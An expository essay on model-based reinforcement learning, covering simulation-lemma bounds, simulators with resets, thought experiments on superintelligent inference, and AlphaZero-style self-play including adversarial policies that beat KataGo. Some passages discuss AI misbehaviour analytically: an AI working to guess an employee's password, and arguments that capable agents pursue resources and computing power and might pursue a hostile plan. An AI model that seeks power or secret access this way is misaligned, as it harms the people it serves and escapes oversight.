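Fix a policy, and let *V* be its true value and *V̂* its value in the model. Both obey Bellman's equation for that policy, with true probabilities *P* and model probabilities *P̂*. If the rewards are right, subtracting one equation from the other gives

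$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s)-\hat P(s'\mid s)\big)\hat V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)$$

The first sum is the damage from a wrong prediction at this step. At worst the model moves a probability of δ from the best state to the worst one, and their values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the damage is at most γδ/(1 − γ). The second sum is the error that remains at the next state. If Δ is the largest error in any state, this part is at most γΔ. Therefore Δ ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives

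$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)|\le\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The horizon enters twice because an error at one step can affect every later step, and each step can introduce a new error. At γ = 0.99, a one-step error of 0.01 gives a bound of 99, which is useless on a scale that ends at 100. An error of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 1. Reward errors do much less harm, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. If the model gets every reward wrong by 0.01, the value is off by at most 1.

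Part of the problem lies in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the argument lets the model misplace a fresh 1 per cent of the probability at every step, so that after 100 steps all of it has gone astray. In fact at least 0.99^100 of it, or 37 per cent, is still in the right place. Keeping track of this overlap leads to the bound

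$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

which is about 50 instead of 99 for the pump. For a one-step error of 0.0001 it hardly changes anything.

Nobody can improve the new bound without further assumptions, because a simple case reaches it exactly. Suppose the real pump earns 1 point a second for ever, but in the model it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down for good each second. The true value is 100 and the model's is about 50. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a model that leaves out a real risk of breakdown predicts 100 points for a policy that earns about 50. Lobel and Parr also show that a planner who picks the best policy in the model will fall short of the truly best policy by at most twice the error in value, which again guarantees almost nothing when the one-step error is 0.01.

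Yet models with errors of this size often work. In the pump example, a million samples per pair leave a one-step error of around 0.01 if the next state is spread evenly over all 500 conditions. With that one-step error, the lemma allows an error of 50 points, while the sample bound puts the loss at about 1, up to constant factors. The lemma's figure is larger because it also covers errors that are all in the same direction, whereas sampling errors are random and mostly cancel.

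The lemma also assumes that a single wrong step can lose all future reward, which is true if the pump breaks down but not if it recovers. If no two conditions differ by more than 5 points in value, 5 replaces 1/(1 − γ) in the first part of the argument, and the bound falls from 99 to about 5. The lemma uses the largest error in any state, even one that never occurs. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average error over the states the policy visits in the model. Total variation is also a harsh measure for physical systems. If a model predicts with certainty that a ball will land a millimetre from where it does land, its error is 1, the maximum, though a robot could still catch the ball.

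However, I would not rely too much on errors cancelling when a planner searches through many policies, because it picks the one with the highest predicted value and so tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates. A model learned from records is also most reliable in the situations the old policy reached, and a better policy may well reach different ones. The 2022 survey gives a second form of the lemma with a separate term for this mismatch, which grows as the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

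*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the work of Lobel and Parr that further improvement has to come from how people train simulators, because better analysis can add little. A common practical response is to use only short rollouts (sequences of imagined steps), so that errors have less time to build up.

### Starting from any state

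Apart from being fast, a simulator lets a program start wherever it likes. Gene Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, compares several degrees of this freedom:

| Kind of access | Where a run can start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | The usual starting state | Every game begins from the opening position |
| Local simulator | Also any state the program has already visited | A video game with saved positions |
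| Reset distribution | The usual start, or a state drawn at random from a fixed collection | Practice from positions in old games |
| Hybrid resets | A saved state or one from the collection | Both of the above |
| Generative model | Any state | A chess program that can set up any position |

In a small problem, being able to restart from any state makes little difference to the number of samples needed. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) note in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that when a table can hold all the states, the best known bounds on that number are nearly the same with and without a simulator. A program that always has to start from the beginning can still explore such a problem efficiently.

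In large problems, a simulator can greatly reduce the number of samples a program needs. Wang and colleagues assume that the value of each action under the best policy is a weighted sum of *d* known features, with unknown weights, and that the best action always beats the next best by a clear margin. Under these assumptions, the number of samples needed with a simulator grows only as a fixed power of *d* and the number of steps *H*, while a program without one can need at least 2 to the power *c* · min(*d*, *H*) samples, where *c* is a constant.

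Their proof uses a game with one secret action among a huge number. Each move has at least a one-half chance of ending the game. The player learns nothing about the secret action from the rewards without choosing it or surviving to the last step. With 4,000 features, the game has about a million actions, and the chance of surviving 20 moves is at most about one in a million. An ordinary player therefore needs roughly a million games.

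A player with a simulator can go straight to the last step. The reward there is a weighted sum of the features, so about 4,000 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for the weights and identify the secret action. If the numbers of features and moves both double, the ordinary player needs around a trillion games, while the player with the simulator needs 8,000 queries. Both players face the same rules and randomness, so the whole advantage comes from choosing the starting state. However, the proof depends on an exponentially large number of actions, which few practical problems have.

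Being able to restart anywhere does not help with every problem. The path with 40 forks remains just as hard if the program does not know where the prize is. In his thesis, Li studies programs that have to find the best policy in a given set. Even with a generative model, they can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon. He also studies problems in which a few hidden situations lie behind endlessly varied observations, such as camera images. In general, neither saved states nor a fixed collection of starting states alone makes these problems tractable. A program with both can learn efficiently if the collection covers the possible situations well enough.

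Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, shows that good coverage of the states can be insufficient for programs that have only the fixed collection. He constructs problems in which no policy reaches any state more than four times as often as the restarts do, and the set of policies contains the best one, yet the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the horizon. The construction resembles a combination lock. Starting halfway along is not a shortcut, because the rewards show whether the next action is right only if the program already knows the rest of the combination. The program also cannot learn to recognise its surroundings, because it practically never sees the same observation twice.

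Under a stricter condition, that the collection also covers everything any single action can lead to, the exponent grows only with the square root of the horizon, so a horizon four times as long doubles it. Li's method divides the run into √*H* blocks of √*H* steps and learns the last block first. Long blocks require many random trials because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with block length, but very short blocks create more boundaries at which errors can multiply. Blocks of √*H* steps balance these two problems, and Li proves that no method can avoid growth of this order. He obtained the results with GPT 5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model.

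These differences affect how to read results from simulated experiments. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state whether they want to solve the simulator itself or are using it as a stand-in for learning in the real world. In the first case, restarts and thousands of parallel runs are fair, and the measure is total computing. In the second, the program should learn from a single stream of experience, as it would have to outside the simulator, and the measures are how few steps it needs and how well it does while learning. Few papers on new algorithms make the distinction. A program that masters a simulated robot by returning to saved states thousands of times may have solved the simulator with very little computing, but its step count doesn't show how long a real robot would take to learn the same task.

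## Thought experiments: how much could a very strong reasoner infer from little data?

Nobody can write an exact simulator without knowing the rules. The rules of chess can be read in a rule book, but those of gravity took centuries of observation to work out. Since 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have argued about how much of that observation a far better thinker could have skipped, mostly using the example of a falling apple.

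These thought experiments started with Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story set on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on today's IQ tests. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. Over seven weeks they encode 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, and then stop for ten years. Scientists arrange the bits in a grid and look for theories that predict them. To guard against overfitting, they show students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The two theories that survive are that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it is the output of a cellular automaton. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits favour the picture theory, with the objects having moved slightly. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as predicted.

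Yudkowsky concludes that people use only a tiny part of the information from their senses. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as curved space and time, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

The story can be read as claiming that data contain far more than people get out of them or, more strongly, that a good enough thinker hardly needs to observe at all. It mainly supports the weaker claim, because its scientists spend decades on a few grids and already know the physics of their own world. One early commenter objected that an AI with only a few frames would have no such world to compare them with. The mathematics, at least, does not depend on observation. Riemann, for example, described curved spaces long before Einstein needed them.

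A reasoner can also "consider" a theory merely by listing it. One that lists every possible law would include general relativity before seeing the first frame. The claim is interesting only if the frames make the theory probable enough to act on.

### Counting observations

Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" with probability *p*. A "yes" rules out 1 − *p* of the probability and a "no" rules out *p*, so on average the answer rules out 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than half.

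Suppose there are 2^40 equally likely hypotheses, or about a trillion. Identifying the right one takes at least 40 yes/no observations on average, even if each splits the remaining hypotheses exactly in half. A weaker reasoner who extracts a tenth of a bit from each observation, and so rules out about 7 per cent of the possibilities each time, needs about 400. Better reasoning can therefore reduce the number of observations by at most a factor of ten. If each observation were a six-month drug trial and the trials had to run one after another, the weaker reasoner would take 200 years and a perfect one 20.

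A reasoner can need fewer than 40 observations if it does not treat all the hypotheses as equally likely. Yudkowsky's ideal is *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives a higher starting probability, or *prior*, to those with shorter programs. In a cruder version, the reasoner gives half of the probability to the 1,024 simplest hypotheses and shares the other half among the rest. It then needs about 11 observations if the truth is one of the simple hypotheses, which is 29 fewer than before, and about 41 if it is not, which is one more.

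The saving depends on having the right idea of "simple". A law that is short in one mathematical language may be long in another, and the data do not come with a language. A prior also cannot separate theories that predict the same thing. Suppose theory A takes $L_A$ bits to write down and theory B takes $L_B$, and A predicts each observation better by *k* bits on average. With a starting probability of $2^{-L}$ for each theory, the odds after *n* observations are

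$$\log_2\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})}=(L_B-L_A)+nk$$

If A is 200 bits longer than B but gains 2 bits per observation, it overtakes B after 100 observations. If the gain per observation, *k*, is zero, A never overtakes B, even with unlimited thinking time.

Counting bits alone does not rule out the claim about three frames. An uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, while general relativity takes perhaps a few thousand bits to write down. The claim depends on how many of the bits in the pictures bear on gravity.

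### What three frames can show

Very few of the frames add much information, according to a computational physicist who blogs as titotal and responded to the story in 2023. The first frame rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly before the second, a reasoner could infer that it is a solid three-dimensional object, because points near its centre shift further than points near its edge. The third frame reveals acceleration. After that, each new frame quickly becomes less useful, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

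Three frames of a falling point cannot establish that its acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration. A fourth frame is needed to test whether the acceleration is constant.

Newton's law also means that all masses attract each other, but a webcam cannot show this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with no other forces, each would move about a nanometre. (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently through a slip in the division, but neither distance would be visible on a webcam.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the 18th century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, and ordinary footage would not include such a setup by chance.

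Other explanations fit the falling apple just as well. The camera could be in an accelerating rocket, or the ground could pull on everything equally. Einstein started from the fact that nobody in a small closed cabin can tell gravity from steady acceleration, so the apple might well suggest his theory to a brilliant reasoner, but its fall would not be evidence for that theory over the simpler ones.

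Commenters answered that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three-dimensional space, because a force that spreads out evenly weakens with the square of the distance. titotal agreed that the law would be worth considering, but asked what in the frames shows that gravity varies with distance at all. In a one-metre fall, the apple moves about 50 nanometres further under an inverse-square law than under constant acceleration. If a pixel covers half a millimetre, that is a ten-thousandth of a pixel, so *k* in the formula is practically zero.

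The dispute then turned to whether Newton's or Einstein's theory is simpler. One commenter argued that Einstein's equations are very short for somebody who knows the geometry of curved spaces well, and that Newton's look simpler only because people take flat space for granted. He added that a theory can be simple to state but slow to simulate. titotal conceded that general relativity might count as simpler for somebody who already knew the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant. Einstein had that knowledge, but a reasoner with three pictures of an apple would not.

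Another commenter estimated that modern physics fits into less than a kilobyte, so a few megabytes of pictures should be ample. But a theory has to explain the picture as well as the apple's motion, so it must also describe the camera, the light, the planet and the fruit, which probably takes far more bits than the laws do. A prior that penalises every bit equally might then give a higher probability to strange laws that produce the picture more directly. The commenter thought a megabyte might cover the extra description and that a gigabyte of video would plausibly be enough, but neither side did the calculation.

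Even if the pictures did contain enough information, finding the theory would take a huge computation. One commenter considered a 64-byte ray tracer, a very compact program that draws pictures by following rays of light. If every atom in the universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, together they would get through all the programs of only up to about 44 bytes. People wrote ray tracers with far less effort because they had already learned from observation how light behaves, so observation replaced computing, which is the opposite of what a simulator does.

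titotal had also played a trick on his readers. The pictures of an apple and some grass that he asked them to study were both computer-generated, by software with no gravity in it. Some replied that a real photograph would contain more, such as traces of the spectrum of sunlight. But an ordinary camera records only three colour values per pixel, which is too few to reconstruct a spectrum, and one of the commenters who had raised the idea agreed that this makes the problem much harder.

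The modest reading holds up well. As one commenter pointed out, astronomers detect planets around other stars from a slight, regular dimming of those stars' light. They can do this because physicists had already worked out the relevant laws in experiments on Earth.

### Known laws and unknown particulars

Laws are the easiest thing for a strong reasoner to infer from little data. They are short, and they are the same everywhere, so evidence from any experiment helps to identify them. The state of a particular object lacks these advantages.

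In a sequel, titotal imagines someone handing over a block of silicon and asking for its band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have. This is hard to calculate even for a perfect crystal. For the actual block, even an exact solution of the equations of quantum mechanics would not give a precise answer, because its impurities, atomic arrangement and temperature are unknown.

In his other example, an AI has chatted with an employee for a week and wants to guess the employee's password. It finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. Even a good model of the employee's parents would not reveal the name, because they adopted the cat from someone who had already named it. The AI can do better than chance by guessing a popular name. Thinking more about the chats would hardly improve that guess, but asking the parents would settle it in a minute.

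A commenter in a later debate asked why, once the laws of physics fit on a postcard, anyone would in principle need further experiments except to save computing. For the perfect crystal, no one would, but the laws do not specify the impurities in the block or the names of any cats.

### What limits a very capable researcher

The discussion became more practical with Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks what millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, could achieve in five to ten years. He borrows the economists' idea of *marginal returns*: an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could play the part of the planes when intelligence is plentiful:

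| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Methods that replace animal experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have more theories than they can test | A bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that orbit each other chaotically | More exact measurement, but only slightly |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Reform of the trial system |
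| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

The most obvious way to lack facts is to lack data. In a chaotic system, small errors in the data grow into large errors in the forecast. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only ten days. How soon new data can be collected depends on how fast events happen in the outside world.

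Amodei expects these limits to be strict at first and to loosen as AI systems design better instruments and choose better experiments. He thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast. His evidence includes CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about the system since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. The delay seems to be partly a failure to think hard enough about known facts, but biologists also spent some of those years on experiments to find out what the system did.

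Several replies concern how long it takes to learn new facts about living things. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten would require much faster experiments and better data. Amodei said in an interview that trials of better-designed drugs might take only a year. In response, Teslo (2026) points out in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a drug's chance of success and the length of its trial are separate matters.

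Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Researchers can test drugs on rats without ovaries, which are an unusually good stand-in for patients, and 84 per cent of final-stage trials succeed, against 58 per cent for drugs in general. Yet these trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers must wait for enough people to break a bone. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development. The rats are good enough for picking promising drugs, but about one in six final-stage trials still fails, and regulators want evidence that a drug reduces fractures in people.

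Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), expects AI simulation or analysis to soon replace many slow steps in drug development, such as some animal safety tests and part of the search for the right dose. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would accept for such methods. Teslo replies, in effect, that the models behind these methods have to learn from human data, which come from trials. Both can be right about drugs that resemble earlier ones, because the old trials supply the data, but Teslo has the better argument for a new kind of drug.

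### When an agent would want more computing power

The same distinction affects a well-known argument about what goals capable AI systems would pursue. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system will try to improve itself and acquire resources, unless its designers prevent this. Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that some intermediate goals, including thinking better and acquiring resources such as computers, are useful for nearly any final goal.

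Omohundro's best-known illustration, in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), is a robot that cares only about playing good chess. It would want money, partly to buy more computing power. Chess suits the argument because the robot has an exact model of the game, and a deeper search will usually find better moves. If it cared only about betting correctly on the ten-sided die in the locked room, extra processors would not help, and it would rather pay someone to open the door so that it could see the die.

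Likewise, a faster computer would speed up the pump controller's training in an exact simulator, but would hardly speed up training on the real pump. An agent therefore has the strongest motive to acquire computing power when it already has a good model of what it wants to influence.

Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent with reliable expert advice, which may need little intelligence of its own. The sea squirt is his example of an animal that stops needing to think. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. By contrast, he expects an agent with almost unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence to value better thinking very highly.

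An agent with a poor model has more reason to want extra computing than the locked-room example suggests. If the modest reading of Yudkowsky's story is right, most agents have barely used the data they have, and more computing would help them build a better model from it. It would also help them choose which experiments to run. Another processor becomes almost worthless only when an agent has got nearly everything it can from its data.

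At that point the agent would seek laboratories, sensors and trial volunteers, and money to pay for them, so the broader argument about resources still holds. But titotal argues that experiments take time and give other people a chance to notice a hostile plan. Unlike a chess robot, which can do its extra computation inside a data centre, a system that has to test its ideas on patients must recruit them first.

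## Experiments in board games with exact rules

For about 70 years, researchers have tested what programs can learn by practicing board games. Because the rules define an exact simulator, a program's mistakes cannot come from wrong facts about the game.

### From checkers to AlphaGo

When Samuel's checkers program practised, it moved its estimate of each position towards its estimate of a later position in the same game. If such a program puts White's chance of winning at 60 per cent and a few moves later at 70 per cent, it raises the earlier estimate a little. Researchers now call this *temporal-difference learning*. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined it with a neural network in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that came close to the best human players after about 1.5 million games against itself. The dice helped, because random rolls lead to a wide range of positions even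 when players are cautious.

Go took another twenty years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that nobody had found rules of thumb for Go that worked, so programs had to learn them from game records or self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

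In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then trained a program without the human games. The program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

### One turn of the AlphaZero loop

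AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position *s*, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value *v*, which estimates the result for the player to move on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). At first these outputs are meaningless, because the network's weights are random. A training game then goes as follows:

1. The program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each follows a line of play until it reaches a position that is new to the search, gets the network's *v* for that position, and adds it to the average value of every move along the line.
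2. The program plays one of the moves, favouring those that the search visited most, and searches again from the new position.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. For every position in the game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's visit shares and its value towards *z*.

This kind of search is called *Monte Carlo tree search*. At each position along a line, it takes the move *a* with the highest score

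$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of visits and *c* controls how much the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a position's moves 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 90 visits and an average value of 0.1. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 10 visits and an average value of 0.4. A scores 0.17 and B scores 0.49, so the next simulation tries B.

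If B ends up with 600 of the 800 visits, the training target for B is 75 per cent, where the network had proposed 10. In later games the network will suggest B sooner, and the search can spend more of its simulations on what comes after it. The quantity that training reduces is

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_a$ is a move's share of the visits, $p_a$ is the network's probability for it, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

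The search can correct the network because it evaluates later positions, where more of a move's consequences are visible. Some lines of play reach the end of the game, where the rules give an exact score that replaces the network's estimate.

Even a fully trained network plays much worse without the search. Playing strength is measured in *Elo* points, a scale on which a lead of *d* points gives an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, or about 75 per cent for a lead of 200. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and at 3,055 when it simply played the move its network rated most probable. If the formula holds for so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

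### Where the rules enter

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists all the knowledge of a game that AlphaZero is given before training. During search, AlphaZero uses the rules to generate the position after each move, detect the end of the game and score the result. It also uses them to remove illegal moves from the network's proposals. The rules determine what the network's input must contain, such as whether a player may still castle. The typical number of legal moves sets the amount of random exploration. Nobody has to record how opponents play, because in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a copy of the program can serve as the opponent.

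Human Go players stop when both can see who owns each part of the board, and their scoring conventions are not well defined if a game ends earlier. A program that plays at random may stop at any point, so AlphaGo Zero trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a score for any position, and a limit of 722 moves per game.

When the rules are exact, every finished game has a correct result, which labels every position in the game. AlphaZero therefore gets about a hundred labels from each game by computing alone. However, each label records who won that game, and a player in a lost position sometimes wins because the opponent blunders.

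### Games played and games on record

The programs played these numbers of games against themselves:

| Training run | Games | Time | Training steps | Positions per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 700,000 | 2,048 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 3.1 million | 2,048 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 700,000 | 4,096 |
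| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 700,000 | 4,096 |
| AlphaZero, Go (early run) | 21 million | 34 hours | 700,000 | 4,096 |

Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that the final Go version of AlphaZero trained for longer, 13 days. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to play the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. AlphaGo Zero trained its network on 64 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so if a game lasts 200 moves, its 4.9 million games took about 12 years of search time. To finish in three days, it had to run roughly 1,500 searches at once.

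In chess, AlphaZero finished about 1,400 games a second. At 40 milliseconds a move, 5,000 processors can make about 4 billion moves in nine hours. Each move involved 800 simulations, so the program ran about 3 trillion simulations in that time.

The first AlphaGo learned from about 160,000 games played by strong amateurs on the KGS Go server, and AlphaGo Zero's shorter run produced 30 times as many. But in chess, there are more recorded human games than games AlphaZero played, because the website Lichess has published billions. The number of games therefore can't be the whole explanation.

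Silver and colleagues compared self-play with learning from human games by training an identical network on the KGS games. The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. A game record gives only one move per position, from a player of fixed strength, whereas self-play gives a set of move probabilities already improved by search, from games that get better as the program does.

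AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later replaced some of them with variations unknown to professionals. It was slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that beginners learn almost at once.

In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program whose evaluation rules people had written and tuned by hand, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish.

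### How much strength computing buys

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how playing strength grows with computing in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them and had the snapshots play some 700 million games.

On every board, strength stayed flat at first, then rose steadily without sudden jumps and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in training computing added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's training computing therefore leads by 150 points and wins about 70 per cent of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds.

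Jones compares this with a toy game in which players draw random numbers and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. More computing may similarly give a Hex program more strategies to pick from, though Jones says the agreement between the two games could be a coincidence.

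Perfect play needed seven times as much computing each time the board grew by one row and one column, although the rules hardly changed. On a 9 × 9 board it took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, 11 × 11 would take about six days and 19 × 19 nearly 100,000 years.

Jones also varied how long the programs searched during play. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of a single position. He had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same gain in strength, because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But a program must search again at every move, so longer training is more worthwhile for a program that will play many games.

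The same smooth pattern appeared in two other games, but computing bought less. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained programs for Connect Four and for Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They define a player's strength γ so that A's expected score against B is $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$, and found that

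$$\gamma\propto C^{0.55}$$

where *C* is training computing. Twice the computing then gives 59 per cent of the points, and winning two thirds of them takes about 3.5 times as much. On the same scale the exponent for Hex is about 1.3. Neumann and Gros could not say why it differs, but the games and the shapes of the networks were both different.

They also found that with unlimited training, strength grows with the number of weights *N* as $N^{0.88}$. Setting the two laws equal gives a best network size of $N\propto C^{0.55/0.88}$, so with ten times the computing, the best network is about four times as large. Larger networks also reached a given strength after fewer games.

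*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the method to single-player tasks by counting the program with the higher score on a task as the winner. It again finds that Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of computing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that strength may keep growing without limit in games where nobody knows the best strategy. Such gains can stop mattering in practice, as in chess, where programs have long been able to beat any human.

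Training also takes much less computing than it once did. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that started from random play and reached 3,251 Elo after two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The rating comes from games against limited versions of Stockfish, with 100,000 simulations per move. Without search, the same network was rated only 1,658.

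### Odd strategies that beat Go programs

KataGo is a free Go program that trains much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat it. These opponents trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and used its network to predict its replies during search.

The first opponent left a few stones inside KataGo's territory. A human player would treat them as dead, but under Tromp-Taylor rules they stop the territory around them from counting. KataGo passed, the opponent passed too, and the game ended with the opponent ahead. The opponent won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo had trained under the same scoring rules, so the failure did not come from missing information about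 them.

After the researchers blocked early passing, they trained another opponent. This opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. The strategy won over 97 per cent of games when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level, and 72 per cent when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Human experts have learned to use the strategy, and it also works against other strong Go programs.

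Most amateurs beat the opponent that wins this way, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Elo cannot represent such a circle, because under its formula a player who beats a stronger opponent will usually beat a weaker one too. A smooth rise in Elo can therefore hide a weakness that no opponent in the test group exploits.

Searching longer often fails to help because the network determines which moves the search explores. If *c* = 1 in the scoring formula, the network gives the saving move a probability of one in 10,000, and the favourite's estimated value is 0.3 higher, the search will first try the saving move after about 9 million simulations.

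Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three possible repairs:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings. KataGo then stopped losing to the original opponent. But further training brought that opponent's win rate back up from 0 to as much as 92 per cent, using 8 per cent of the computing spent on the defence.
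- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. A new attacker still won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations per move, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing.
- They replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Ring attacks beat this program as well.

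The last result makes self-play a more likely cause than the type of network. Two copies of a program share the same blind spot, so neither sets a trap that the other would fall into, and large rings under attack seldom come up in their games. The program then learns to judge whether a group is safe in a way that works for nearly all the groups it meets. In theory, idealised forms of self-play approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical training covers only a tiny fraction of Go's positions.

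The first repair supports this explanation, because practice on the right positions removed the known weakness without any change to the rules. But the nine-round experiment included plenty of rings, and attacks with slightly different rings still worked. Humans find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against. Missing practice is therefore only part of the explanation, because the network also failed to generalise from the rings it had seen.

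### Games with known answers

Connect Four is small enough for a computer to solve completely, whereas perfect play in Go is unknown. The first player wins Connect Four with best play. Kong, Ram and Yu trained AlphaZero-style programs and checked their moves against exact solvers (*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, 2026). In 60 games of Connect Four, no program played perfectly throughout. The programs chose a best move 79 per cent of the time and usually made their first mistake within the opening moves.

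The test is strict because the solver also ranks wins by speed, so a move that wins more slowly counts as a mistake. Neumann and Gros had measured their programs by game results, and their largest ones came within 10 Elo of a perfect solver, an expected score of about 49 per cent against it. However, Kong and colleagues' programs also made mistakes that changed who won. In 117 of the 814 positions that the solver rated as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win. The training label for each of those 117 positions was +1, although its value under perfect play is −1.

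The other test was Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top left square loses. The first player can always win on any board larger than one square. Suppose the first player opens by taking only the bottom right square. If that move doesn't win, the second player has a winning reply. But the first player could have opened with that reply and left the same board, so a winning opening move exists either way. This proof doesn't show which move it is.

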